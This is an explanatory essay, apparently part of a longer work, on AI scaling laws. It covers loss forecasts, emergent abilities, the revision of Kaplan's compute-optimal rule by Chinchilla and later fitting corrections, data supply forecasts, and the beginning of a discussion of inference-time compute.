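For images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, the fitted loss curve has a floor of 3.13 and an exponent of 0.19. At one petaflop/s-day of compute, the reducible loss (the part above the floor) is only about 0.034. Ten times more compute removes 35% of the reducible loss but lowers the total loss by just 0.4%, so someone who looked only at the total would conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

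That conclusion could be wrong in practice. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their image models to label photographs, accuracy kept improving with model size, even at sizes where the original loss had almost levelled off. Apparently the last small reductions in loss reflected much of what the models needed to learn to recognise objects.

For language, Henighan and colleagues couldn't estimate the floor even with GPT-3's results, so they left it out. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues included one in their formula for text:

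loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*E* is the irreducible loss, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. The paper also reports that the relation between compute and the best achievable loss curves slightly on a logarithmic chart, where it would be a straight line if the 2020 power law were exact.

### The forecast for GPT-4

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss by fitting a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any results from that run, and the final loss was very close to the forecast.

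The GPT-4 forecast was a harder test than GPT-3, because OpenAI extrapolated about a hundred times further and made the forecast before knowing the result. But outsiders can't check it, because OpenAI published a chart without the fitted coefficients or GPT-4's size, data or compute. OpenAI would also have had little reason to publish the chart if the forecast had failed.

The success is little evidence about the specific numbers from 2020, because OpenAI fitted new ones. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data, and the exponent for code could differ from the one for web pages. The shape of the curve did carry over from 2020. OpenAI had also worked on training methods that behave the same way at every model size, and without them a curve fitted to small models might have been useless for predicting the loss of a large one.

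### The breakdown predicted for 10^4 petaflop/s-days

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their formulas contradicted each other at large scale. They had concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models, so training text needed to grow only as about *C*^0.26, where *C* is compute. With text growing that slowly, the text formula lets loss fall only as about *C*^(−0.03), while the compute formula predicts that it falls as *C*^(−0.050). The compute formula therefore eventually predicts a lower loss than a model could reach with that much text.

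"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" put the crossing, where its compute and data scaling laws begin to conflict, at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7. It warned that these numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The paper contains two formulas for the amount of training text required, which differ by about a factor of two because they assume different batch sizes. Switching from one to the other moves the crossing from about 10^4 to about 10^5 petaflop/s-days.

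The contradiction proved only that at least one formula had to fail by the point where they crossed. Kaplan and colleagues went further and conjectured that, at the crossing, Transformers might have learned everything reliable that can be learned from text, with 1.7 as a rough estimate of the irreducible loss.

For a short time, the trend seemed as though it might be bending about where predicted. DeepMind trained Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, using about 6,700 petaflop/s-days of compute. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on Gopher, reports that models from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters followed a nearly straight line, but Gopher departed noticeably from it on many collections of text. DeepMind's researchers thought that either Gopher needed more training or the power law failed at this scale.

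Gopher needed more training. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla was clearly better on a large range of tasks. This suggests that Gopher was not close to the limit of what a model can learn from text, since near that limit, dividing the same compute differently should have made little difference.

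Kaplan and colleagues' formula for models short of both parameters and text could have raised this suspicion earlier:

loss = [(6.4 × 10^13 / *N*)^(0.076/0.103) + 1.8 × 10^13 / *D*]^0.103

Training on 300 billion tokens, as Gopher did, instead of unlimited text raises the loss of a 7.1-billion-parameter model by less than 1%, but raises the loss of a model of Gopher's size by about 8%. A straight line through the smaller models' losses was therefore likely to miss Gopher's even if all the 2020 formulas were right.

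The crossing depended on the advice to add text slowly, which Hoffmann and colleagues overturned when they found that text should grow as about *C*^0.5. At that rate, the 2020 formula for text implies that loss can fall as *C*^(−0.0475). This is almost parallel to the compute formula's *C*^(−0.050), so the two lines no longer cross at any realistic compute budget. Henighan and colleagues had suspected in 2020 that the best balance between model size and text might eventually change.

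Developers have since trained models with far more compute than the predicted crossing point. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 230,000 petaflop/s-days, more than twice the top of Kaplan and colleagues' range, and that Grok 4 used nearly six million. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, while GPT-3.5 scored 70.0% and Chinchilla 67.5%. Better data and methods may explain part of that gain. But OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after training on human feedback, so most of the improvement probably came from the main training run.

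The conjecture that Transformers would stop improving near 10^4 petaflop/s-days of training compute was therefore wrong. The estimate of 1.7 for the irreducible loss is harder to judge, because it depends on how a model divides text into tokens, and the GPT-4 report gives a loss only for code.

### Smooth loss and sudden skills

Someone could forecast a model's loss perfectly and still not know what the model can do. Kaplan and colleagues compared loss to the size of an economy, which can grow smoothly without showing which technologies are behind the growth.

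*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) is mainly about this contrast. The team worked at Anthropic, and several members, including Hernandez, Kaplan and Amodei, had produced OpenAI's earlier measurements. They argued that loss improves predictably and tends to accompany better average performance, but that a single skill can appear abruptly. A single day's weather is harder to predict than a season's average for much the same reason.

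On some tasks, accuracy stayed low in smaller models and rose sharply in larger ones. Three-digit addition is a clear example. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, while the 13-billion-parameter version got 8% and the full model 80%. On MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, versions of Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30% and the full model scored 60%. A group of Google models improved very little on a set of programming problems over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from solving 6% at 68 billion parameters to 13% at 138 billion.

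The Gopher example is weaker than it looks. The 7.1-billion-parameter model was about forty times smaller than the full one, so the score could have risen gradually at sizes in between that nobody trained. In the Google example, the score did double when the model size doubled, but a rise of seven percentage points is a small jump. Addition is the best of the three examples, although the model sizes are far apart there too.

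Scale can also change whether a technique helps, so results from a small model may not predict results from a larger one. OpenAI tested its models on LAMBADA, in which they supply the last word of a passage. Showing them a few solved examples first lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% but raised GPT-3's from 76% to 86%.

Ganguli and colleagues thought this combination was a problem for safety. Predictable loss gives companies the confidence to pay for larger models, but nobody can say in advance what those models will be able to do, and some of their new abilities may be harmful.

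### Are the jumps a product of the scoring?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) described these jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which defines an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from how researchers had scored the models. Most tests of addition give no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When Schaeffer et al. gave partial credit for the same kind of answers, the improvement was gradual. According to Quanta Magazine, the models got more of the digits right as they grew.

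A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that every answer has three digits and that a model is equally likely to get each one right, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is then the cube of the chance for one digit. Applied to the GPT-3 results above:

| Parameters | Whole answer right | Each digit right (implied) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 billion | Under 1% | Under 22% |
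| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The middle column seems to show a sudden jump and the right-hand column steady progress, though both describe the same models. The implied figures are only illustrative because real errors are probably not independent.

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, that the mirage exists only because of the "choice of metric". This goes too far as a reply to Wei and colleagues' practical point. A model that gets 43% of digits right is useless for adding up a bill, and people who rely on the answer care about the strict score. The partial score is still valuable because a forecaster can extrapolate it to work out when the strict score should rise. But the forecaster has to find a suitable partial score and make that forecast before the larger model exists, which is much harder than showing afterwards that a smooth score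 was available.

Some jumps in performance also remain when the score is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by loss instead of size. On certain tasks, performance rose sharply only once loss had fallen below a particular threshold, with both continuous and strict scores. The paper also found that models of different sizes but equal loss did equally well on tasks, provided that they shared the same training text, tokenization and architecture. Henighan and colleagues had already seen this with mathematics problems in 2020. So a small model trained for longer can have an "emergent" ability that a larger one lacks.

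*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports repeatedly training small models to add numbers, changing only the random starting point, and testing them on longer sums than they had trained on. The results fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average. The clusters remained when a continuous score, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, replaced the strict one. One bad digit determines that score, so an average over all digits might look smoother. But if two runs of the same size can end up in different clusters, a forecast based on size can give at best the odds that a model will have the skill.

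*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. Researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal workings during a single training run. The survey leaves open which sudden changes in behaviour come from a real change inside the model.

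### Forecasting GPT-4's coding

OpenAI tried to forecast GPT-4's programming ability directly, using HumanEval, a set of problems that a model solves by writing short Python functions. It recorded its predictions before training finished, using only information from before training began, and based them on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

It forecast the logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem. Averaged over a group of problems, this followed a power law in compute:

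−average of log(pass rate) = α × *C*^(−*k*)

Like partial credit, the logarithm of the solve rate shows progress among models that usually fail. If one small model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and another solves it once in 100, both will probably fail on a single try. On a logarithmic scale, the tenfold difference between them is large, and a forecaster can extend the trend.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

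This is good evidence that developers can forecast a practical skill, but the design left out the most difficult cases. OpenAI used only problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once in many attempts, because it can't estimate a pass rate close to zero. The forecast therefore excluded any ability that small models completely lack, which is the kind that worried Ganguli and colleagues.

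The same report describes a trend that reversed. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger models did worse. In one of the tasks researchers found, Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, even though the outcome may suggest otherwise. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 did well, so extending the earlier trend would have predicted the wrong direction. OpenAI presented the result as an example of an ability that remains hard to predict.

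### How often do benchmark scores follow loss?

A few striking examples can't show how common irregular tasks are. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study and found that scores rose along a simple curve as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores were too noisy, showed no trend, went up and down, got worse or improved suddenly.

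The result for a task could also depend on details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found that scores on three of them followed different patterns in each. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, where the models had more answers to choose from. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because its models were too similar in loss, but a trend appeared in the other study, where the models had a wider range of losses.

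The BoolQ case suggests that 39% may be too low for the largest models. In one of the two studies, the models had at most a billion parameters, and small models that are mostly guessing won't show a trend even if larger ones would. But Lourie and colleagues were describing finished models, and a curve that fits afterwards may still have given a poor forecast, so the share of tasks predictable in advance might be below 39%. They also allow that better methods could make benchmark scores more predictable, as better methods did for training neural networks.

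Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on how much probability a model gives the wrong answers, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Suppose a model raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 30%. It will choose correctly if the most likely wrong answer has 25%, but not if that answer has 35%. Loss on the correct answer improves by the same amount in both cases. To forecast the score, a researcher also has to forecast how the model will divide the remaining probability among the wrong answers.

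Predictions are even less reliable when the training text changes. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, using their loss on a third set of documents. For one reading-comprehension test, which collection looked better depended on whether that third set contained web pages or computer code. A lower loss on one kind of text doesn't guarantee better performance on a task that draws on another kind.

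The link between loss and ability is much stronger when the training text is held fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what researchers can learn about large models from small ones, cites a 2025 study in which loss continued to match ability even when researchers changed a model's size, its design or how it divided text into tokens. But developers rarely hold the text fixed from one generation to the next, because better text is one of their main sources of progress. They also let newer models reason for longer before answering, which can raise a score without changing the loss from the main training run.

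## Why did the 2020 advice on model size have to be revised?

The 2020 advice was to spend most of any extra compute on larger models and to add training text slowly. Kaplan and colleagues derived it from experiments on very small models, but they undercounted compute and used unsuitable training settings, which distorted the results. Hoffmann and colleagues revised the advice in 2022, and later work has mostly confirmed their rule that model size and training text should grow at the same rate. Many developers now deliberately train smaller models than this rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run.

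### The two rules

Both rules give the number of parameters (*N*) and training tokens (*D*) that produce the lowest loss for a given amount of compute (*C*).

| Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Growth for 10 times the compute | Growth for 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | *C*^0.73 | *C*^0.27 | 5.4× parameters, 1.9× tokens | 155× parameters, 6.5× tokens |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | *C*^0.5 | *C*^0.5 | 3.2× each | 32× each |

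Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models learn more from each token. They therefore advised developers with a fixed compute budget to train a large model and stop early, when its loss is still about 10% above its final level. They calculated that a model trained this way would have 2.7 times as many parameters as one trained to within 2% of its final loss, but would reach the same loss with 65% less compute. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

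Hoffmann and colleagues agreed that developers should stop training early, but found that they were stopping too early. They listed five of the largest language models of the time, which had between 0.5 and 1.7 training tokens per parameter. Their results implied that models should have about 20 tokens per parameter.

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, shows how much this changes. With 20 tokens per parameter, *D* = 20*N*, so its budget of 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP gives:

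6 × *N* × 20*N* = 3.15 × 10^23, so *N* ≈ 51 billion parameters and *D* ≈ 1 trillion tokens

GPT-3 was therefore more than three times too large for its compute and was trained on less than a third of the text it should have been. By one of Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, keeping all 175 billion parameters would have required about 3.7 trillion tokens and twelve times the compute.

The 2020 rule would have made GPT-3 even larger. At the batch size Kaplan and colleagues recommended, their published formula gives about 310 billion parameters for GPT-3's training budget. OpenAI followed the advice only partway.

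### Three ways to find the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance in three ways.

The first method was to train models from 70 million to 10 billion parameters for four different lengths of time each, then find which model had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute (*C*). The best model size grew as *C*^0.50.

The second method fixed the compute instead. For each of nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, the researchers trained models of many sizes and adjusted the amount of text so that every run used the whole budget. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models couldn't learn enough and larger ones saw too little text. This best size grew as *C*^0.49, where *C* is the compute budget.

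In the third method, they fitted their loss formula to the final losses of all the runs:

loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

Besides the irreducible loss *E*, the formula has a penalty for too few parameters (the second term) and a penalty for too little text (the third). To find the best split, substitute *D* = *C* / (6*N*):

loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* × (6*N* / *C*)^β

As *N* grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The loss is lowest where a small change in *N* alters the two terms by equal and opposite amounts, which happens when:

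α × *A* / *N*^α = β × *B* / *D*^β

Solving this together with *C* = 6*ND* gives:

*N* = *G* × (*C* / 6)^(β/(α+β)) and *D* = (1 / *G*) × (*C* / 6)^(α/(α+β)), where *G* = (α*A* / β*B*)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, the optimal model size and number of tokens both grow as *C*^0.5, so the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same at every scale. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so the optimal model size grows as about *C*^0.46.

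In this formula, an exponent of 0.73 for parameters would require β to be 2.7 times α, meaning that the penalty for too little text shrinks much faster than the penalty for too few parameters. A developer therefore needs only a little extra text to keep the two penalties in balance, and can use the rest of the added compute for more parameters. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out an apparent contradiction in Kaplan and colleagues' exponents, since the faster-shrinking penalty might seem to be a reason to add more text instead.

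### Chinchilla against Gopher

All three methods implied that Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was far too large for its compute budget. Their estimates of the best size for that budget were between 40 and 70 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the top of this range for Chinchilla and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with Gopher's 300 billion.

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost every measure. It had a lower loss on every part of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. On MMLU, it scored higher in 51 of the 57 subjects, the same in two and lower in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a broad collection of tests, it averaged 65.1%, compared with Gopher's 54.4%. It also needed only about a quarter as much compute to run.

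Some of this advantage came from changes unrelated to the balance between size and text. Chinchilla also had a better optimizer, stored its parameters more precisely during training and divided text into tokens slightly differently. When Hoffmann and colleagues tested the first two changes on a 680-million-parameter model, it performed clearly better. They also warned that a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen some of the test material.

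A smaller experiment in the same paper is cleaner evidence for the revised rule. For a budget of 10^21 FLOP, the 2020 rule recommended 4.68 billion parameters and the first of the new methods recommended 2.86 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model close to each size, with the same batch size, learning rate and proportions, and the smaller model ended with the lower loss.

### What went wrong in 2020

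Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the timing of changes to the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers usually reduce it towards the end of training, which lowers the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues had timed this reduction for runs of about 130 billion tokens but also used losses from much earlier in those runs. A run designed to end at the earlier point would have reached a lower loss, so their method underestimated what models could achieve with less text.

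This explanation was reasonable but mostly wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues repeated the 2020 experiment on two collections of web text, using models from 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced the mistaken result, then corrected the suspected causes one after another. The table shows the exponent for model size after each correction.

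| Set-up | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' set-up, closely matched | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Also counting the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Also matching the learning-rate reduction to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Tuning the training settings for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 | 0.518 |

Matching the learning-rate reduction to each run changed the exponent by only 0.03, although Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that a mismatch explained the 2020 result. The final set-up did not reduce the learning rate at all, and its exponent was still close to one half. The best model size it predicted for Chinchilla's compute was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

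The first real cause was how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters and computation. A language model has a table with a row of parameters for every token in its vocabulary, and they left these *embedding* parameters out of their counts. Looking up one row at the start takes almost no computation, but the last layer has to score every possible next token, and they left out that computation too.

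Leaving the vocabulary table out of the parameter count makes little difference for a large model but a big difference for a small one. Based on dimensions that Kaplan and colleagues give, a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has about 1.5 billion parameters by their count, and the table adds only 80 million. A model with two layers and a width of 128 has 393,000 parameters by the same count, but the table adds 6.4 million. The count therefore made the smallest models appear to need far less compute than they did. They looked like the best choice for tiny compute budgets, and because the error shrank as budgets grew, the best model size seemed to rise very steeply with budget.

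The second cause was the *warm-up*, an initial phase in which developers raise the learning rate gradually to keep training stable. Kaplan and colleagues used the same 3,000-step warm-up for most runs, or about 1.6 billion tokens. Some small models should have trained on less text than that in total, so the warm-up made them train for too long. As budgets became large enough for this not to matter, the best amount of text appeared to grow slowly, so it seemed that nearly all the extra compute should go toward larger models.

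The third cause was the other training settings, especially batch size. With half a million tokens in each batch, a small model on a small budget made only a few hundred updates, probably too few. Kaplan and colleagues corrected for this by estimating what smaller batches would have achieved, which lowered their exponent from 0.88 to 0.73. Porian and colleagues found an exponent of 0.717 when they used well-tuned settings but reintroduced the miscounting and the long warm-up. Those two mistakes therefore explain most of the error in the published rule.

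Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a partly similar conclusion without repeating the experiment at full scale. They assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula was right and asked what someone would find by applying Kaplan and colleagues' way of counting to models of the size used in 2020. They approximated the total number of parameters as:

total parameters = *N* + 47,491 × *N*^(1/3)

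*N* is the number of parameters in a model, excluding embeddings. When *N* is about 10 million, the embeddings have as many parameters as the rest of the model, and in smaller models they have more. Pearce and Song simulated 20 models ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion and estimated the exponent for how the best model size grows with compute. They got 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted embeddings and 0.74 when they left them out.

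If the counting alone produces 0.74, the warm-up has nothing left to explain, so the two studies don't fully agree. Porian and colleagues' explanation is more convincing because they trained models with about as much compute as the 2020 experiments, around a thousand times as much as Pearce and Song used. Pearce and Song's simulation also assumed that every model trained well, so it could not have detected a warm-up problem. But the size of each step in Porian and colleagues' table may depend on the order in which they made the corrections.

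All of these causes matter less as models grow. Hoffmann and colleagues avoided much of the problem by using larger models, most of them above 500 million parameters, whereas many models in the 2020 study had fewer than 100 million. Kaplan and colleagues had listed some relevant doubts in an appendix, which gave anyone planning a model a hundred times larger than theirs good reason to check their results. They wrote that short training runs might benefit from higher learning rates, which they hadn't tried, and that they might have neglected to tune other important settings.

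### A mistake in the 2022 paper

The third method's results differed from those of the other two more than Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged. The small difference between exponents of 0.46 and 0.50 has a large effect over many orders of magnitude of compute. For a model with a trillion parameters, the first method gave an optimum of 21 trillion training tokens, the second 27 trillion and the third 94 trillion.

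Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced this disagreement to a fitting error. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered data for 245 training runs from a chart in the original paper. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its dot, and its loss, to within about 0.01, from the dot's colour. They then left out five runs with unusually high losses and refitted the same formula.

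| Fit | *E* | *A* | *B* | α | β | Exponent for model size | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 411 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.46 | About 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 2,085 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.51 | About 20 |

The formula has five constants, and a computer has to search for the combination that fits best. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the procedure, which starts from every point on a grid of 4,500 combinations and keeps the best result. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up. This made the errors so small that the search stopped too early, as one of their paper's lead authors later confirmed.

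The original paper gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent, which is far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the penalty for limited text by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

With the corrected constants, a trillion-parameter model needs about 16 trillion tokens instead of 94 trillion. Chinchilla was unaffected because its 20 tokens per parameter matched the results of the first two methods. The original constants misled only people who used the published formula for their own calculations.

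### How firm is the rule of 20 tokens per parameter?

Later studies support growing model size and training data equally more strongly than they support the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tests the results under various disturbances and concludes that the guidance is robust. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) refits the recovered data with a different formula and gets almost exactly equal growth, with exponents of 0.51 and 0.49, but its best ratio is 36 tokens per parameter.

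The ratio also depends on which experiments researchers run. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey that includes new fits, reports that limiting the range of ratios tested moves the estimated optimum for budgets above 10^22 FLOP, to below 18 in one case and above 22 in another. The quality of the training text may matter too. The Chinese company DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2 and attributed it to better data. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same dataset and suspect that DeepSeek trained on some of the text more than once.

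The formula itself is also open to question. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), it fits Hoffmann and colleagues' data less well than more flexible methods do, though a flexible fit gives a similar optimal split. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula that links parameters and text more closely, as Kaplan and colleagues' formula did. In one comparison, its formula nearly halved the error within the range of the data but made little difference far outside it. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the trend in the best model size curved slightly downwards at high compute, so even smaller models might be best for very large budgets.

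A developer doesn't need the exact ratio. Moving from 20 to 36 tokens per parameter on the same budget makes the model only about 25% smaller. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20% more compute to reach the same loss. This tolerance may help explain why the 2020 error did little visible harm at first.

### What the revision was worth

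The corrected formula roughly estimates how much compute the old imbalance wasted. The table splits each model's reducible loss into its two parts, and the last column compares each model's compute with what a well-balanced model would have needed to reach the same loss.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for limited size | Penalty for limited text | Compute used, relative to a balanced model |
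|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.13 | 1.6× |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.0× |
| Megatron-Turing | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.04 | 0.14 | 2.9× |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.0× |

The numbers are illustrative, because the developers used different text and methods, but they show a clear pattern. Megatron-Turing had three times as many parameters as GPT-3. The extra parameters reduced the already small penalty for limited model size by only 0.02, and Megatron-Turing's shortage of text was slightly worse than GPT-3's.

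Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 3.7-fold gain to the revision at the 2023 level of compute. The gain is small at the scale of the 2020 experiments and grows with compute, but it stays below tenfold across much of the range that developers now use. The estimate assumes that developers had followed the 2020 rule exactly, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which rule many developers used.

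The estimate of 3.7 may be too high. Applying the corrected constants to a model that followed the 2020 rule at the same compute, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, gives a saving of only 1.5 to 2.4 times, depending on its batch size. Either way, the revision brought a one-off gain comparable to about a year of the algorithmic progress measured for language models.

### Why developers train past the optimum

The 2022 rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but training isn't the only cost. With inference included, the total is:

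total compute = 6*ND* + 2*N* × tokens processed in use

By the corrected formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla could reach the same loss if it were trained on 3.6 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Training it would take about 30% more compute, but each token processed after training would take half as much. Once users had put about 2.5 trillion tokens through it, the smaller model would have used less compute in total, including training.

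Longer training can't make up for smaller size indefinitely. The penalty for limited size doesn't depend on the amount of training text, so the formula implies that a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could never match Chinchilla's loss, however long it trained. Better text or methods could lower that limit.

In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana and Frankle (2023) added the cost of inference to the scaling law and found that developers who expected around a billion requests should train smaller models for longer than the 2022 rule recommends. Kaplan and colleagues had already mentioned in an appendix that a smaller model is useful when inference cost matters.

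Meta took this much further with Llama 3 in 2024, training the 8-billion-parameter version on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. The same compute could have trained a model of about 77 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. That larger model would probably have been better, but it would have cost nearly ten times as much to run and would not have fitted on an ordinary graphics card.

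The largest version of Llama 3 stayed much closer to the optimum. Meta had estimated from scaling experiments that the best choice was 402 billion parameters and 16.6 trillion tokens, and it trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, about 39 per parameter. Meta still used the same kind of calculation as the 2022 rule when the training budget was the main constraint, and ignored it for the small model because running costs mattered more. The small model therefore doesn't show that the rule was wrong.

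### When will the text run out?

Under the 2020 rule, text was hardly a constraint, because a thousandfold increase in compute required only six or seven times as many tokens, compared with 32 times as many under the 2022 rule. Using their first method, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a ten-trillion-parameter model would need 216 trillion tokens, and they noted that such amounts were far beyond anything then in use.

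*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2022) compared the growth of training datasets with the amount of text in existence. It forecast that developers would probably exhaust high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and carefully selected web pages, before 2026, and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

The forecast of demand for training text was about right. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that there were 4.6 to 17 trillion words of high-quality text. At Kaplan and colleagues' average of 1.4 tokens per word, the largest Llama 3 model was trained on about 11 trillion words, so developers were using datasets within that range by 2024.

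The 2022 paper "Will We Run Out of Data?" underestimated the supply of high-quality training text. Its 2024 revision raised the estimate about fivefold because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be at least as useful as curated collections. The revision also took account of evidence that models can train on the same text several times without much loss of quality. Chinchilla had already done this on a small scale, training on its Wikipedia text 3.4 times.

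The revised forecast put the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projected that developers would use datasets of that size between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if they kept training small models on very large amounts of text. It is too early to score this forecast. Alibaba's Qwen3 models of 2025 used about 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the central estimate, and some of that text was written by other models. If models can learn well from such text, the stock of human writing will be a much weaker limit than either forecast implied.

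## What did training-compute figures miss once models used more compute to answer?

In 2018, OpenAI measured the compute used in single training runs because it expected that number to track how powerful the best models were. This worked reasonably well while language models answered straight away. From September 2024, developers released models that generate a long stretch of reasoning before answering, and the same trained model could score very differently depending on how much compute it used per question. Training compute still separates stronger from weaker models when developers use the same methods, but the model with the larger training run is often not the better one when methods differ.

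OpenAI noted in 2018 that inference already took up most neural-network compute, but it reasonably treated this mainly as good news for training, because a company with many inference chips could use some of them for a training run. OpenAI also had good reason at the time to reject total computing capacity as a measure, since the difficulty of running chips in parallel limited how much of that capacity one model could put to use.

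### How a trained model can use more compute

The simplest way for a model to use more compute is to write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before its answer. Each token takes compute to generate, so reasoning that is 30 times longer takes at least 30 times as much compute.

A developer can also have the model attempt the same question many times. Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts is right is:

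1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

The hard part is finding the right answer among the wrong ones. The developer can take the most common answer, run tests if the answer is a program, or train a second model, called a *verifier*, to score the attempts. If the verifier can score partial solutions, the system can also *search*, dropping bad attempts early and continuing the promising ones.

These methods are known as *inference-time scaling*. They don't change the model's parameters, so they add nothing to its training compute, but the *reinforcement learning* that makes long reasoning useful adds to it. During this training, the model attempts problems, a program checks the results, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, but it counts as training compute, as AlphaGo Zero's practice games did in 2018. Forethought's *Inference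 Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) distinguishes inference during training from inference in deployment. The distinction matters for laws that base duties on training compute.

### Exchanging training for search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) estimated how much compute used during play could replace a given amount of training compute. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. The networks learned by AlphaZero's method, which looks ahead from the current position before each move. The number of positions it examines can be changed without retraining, and Jones varied it from 1 to 512.

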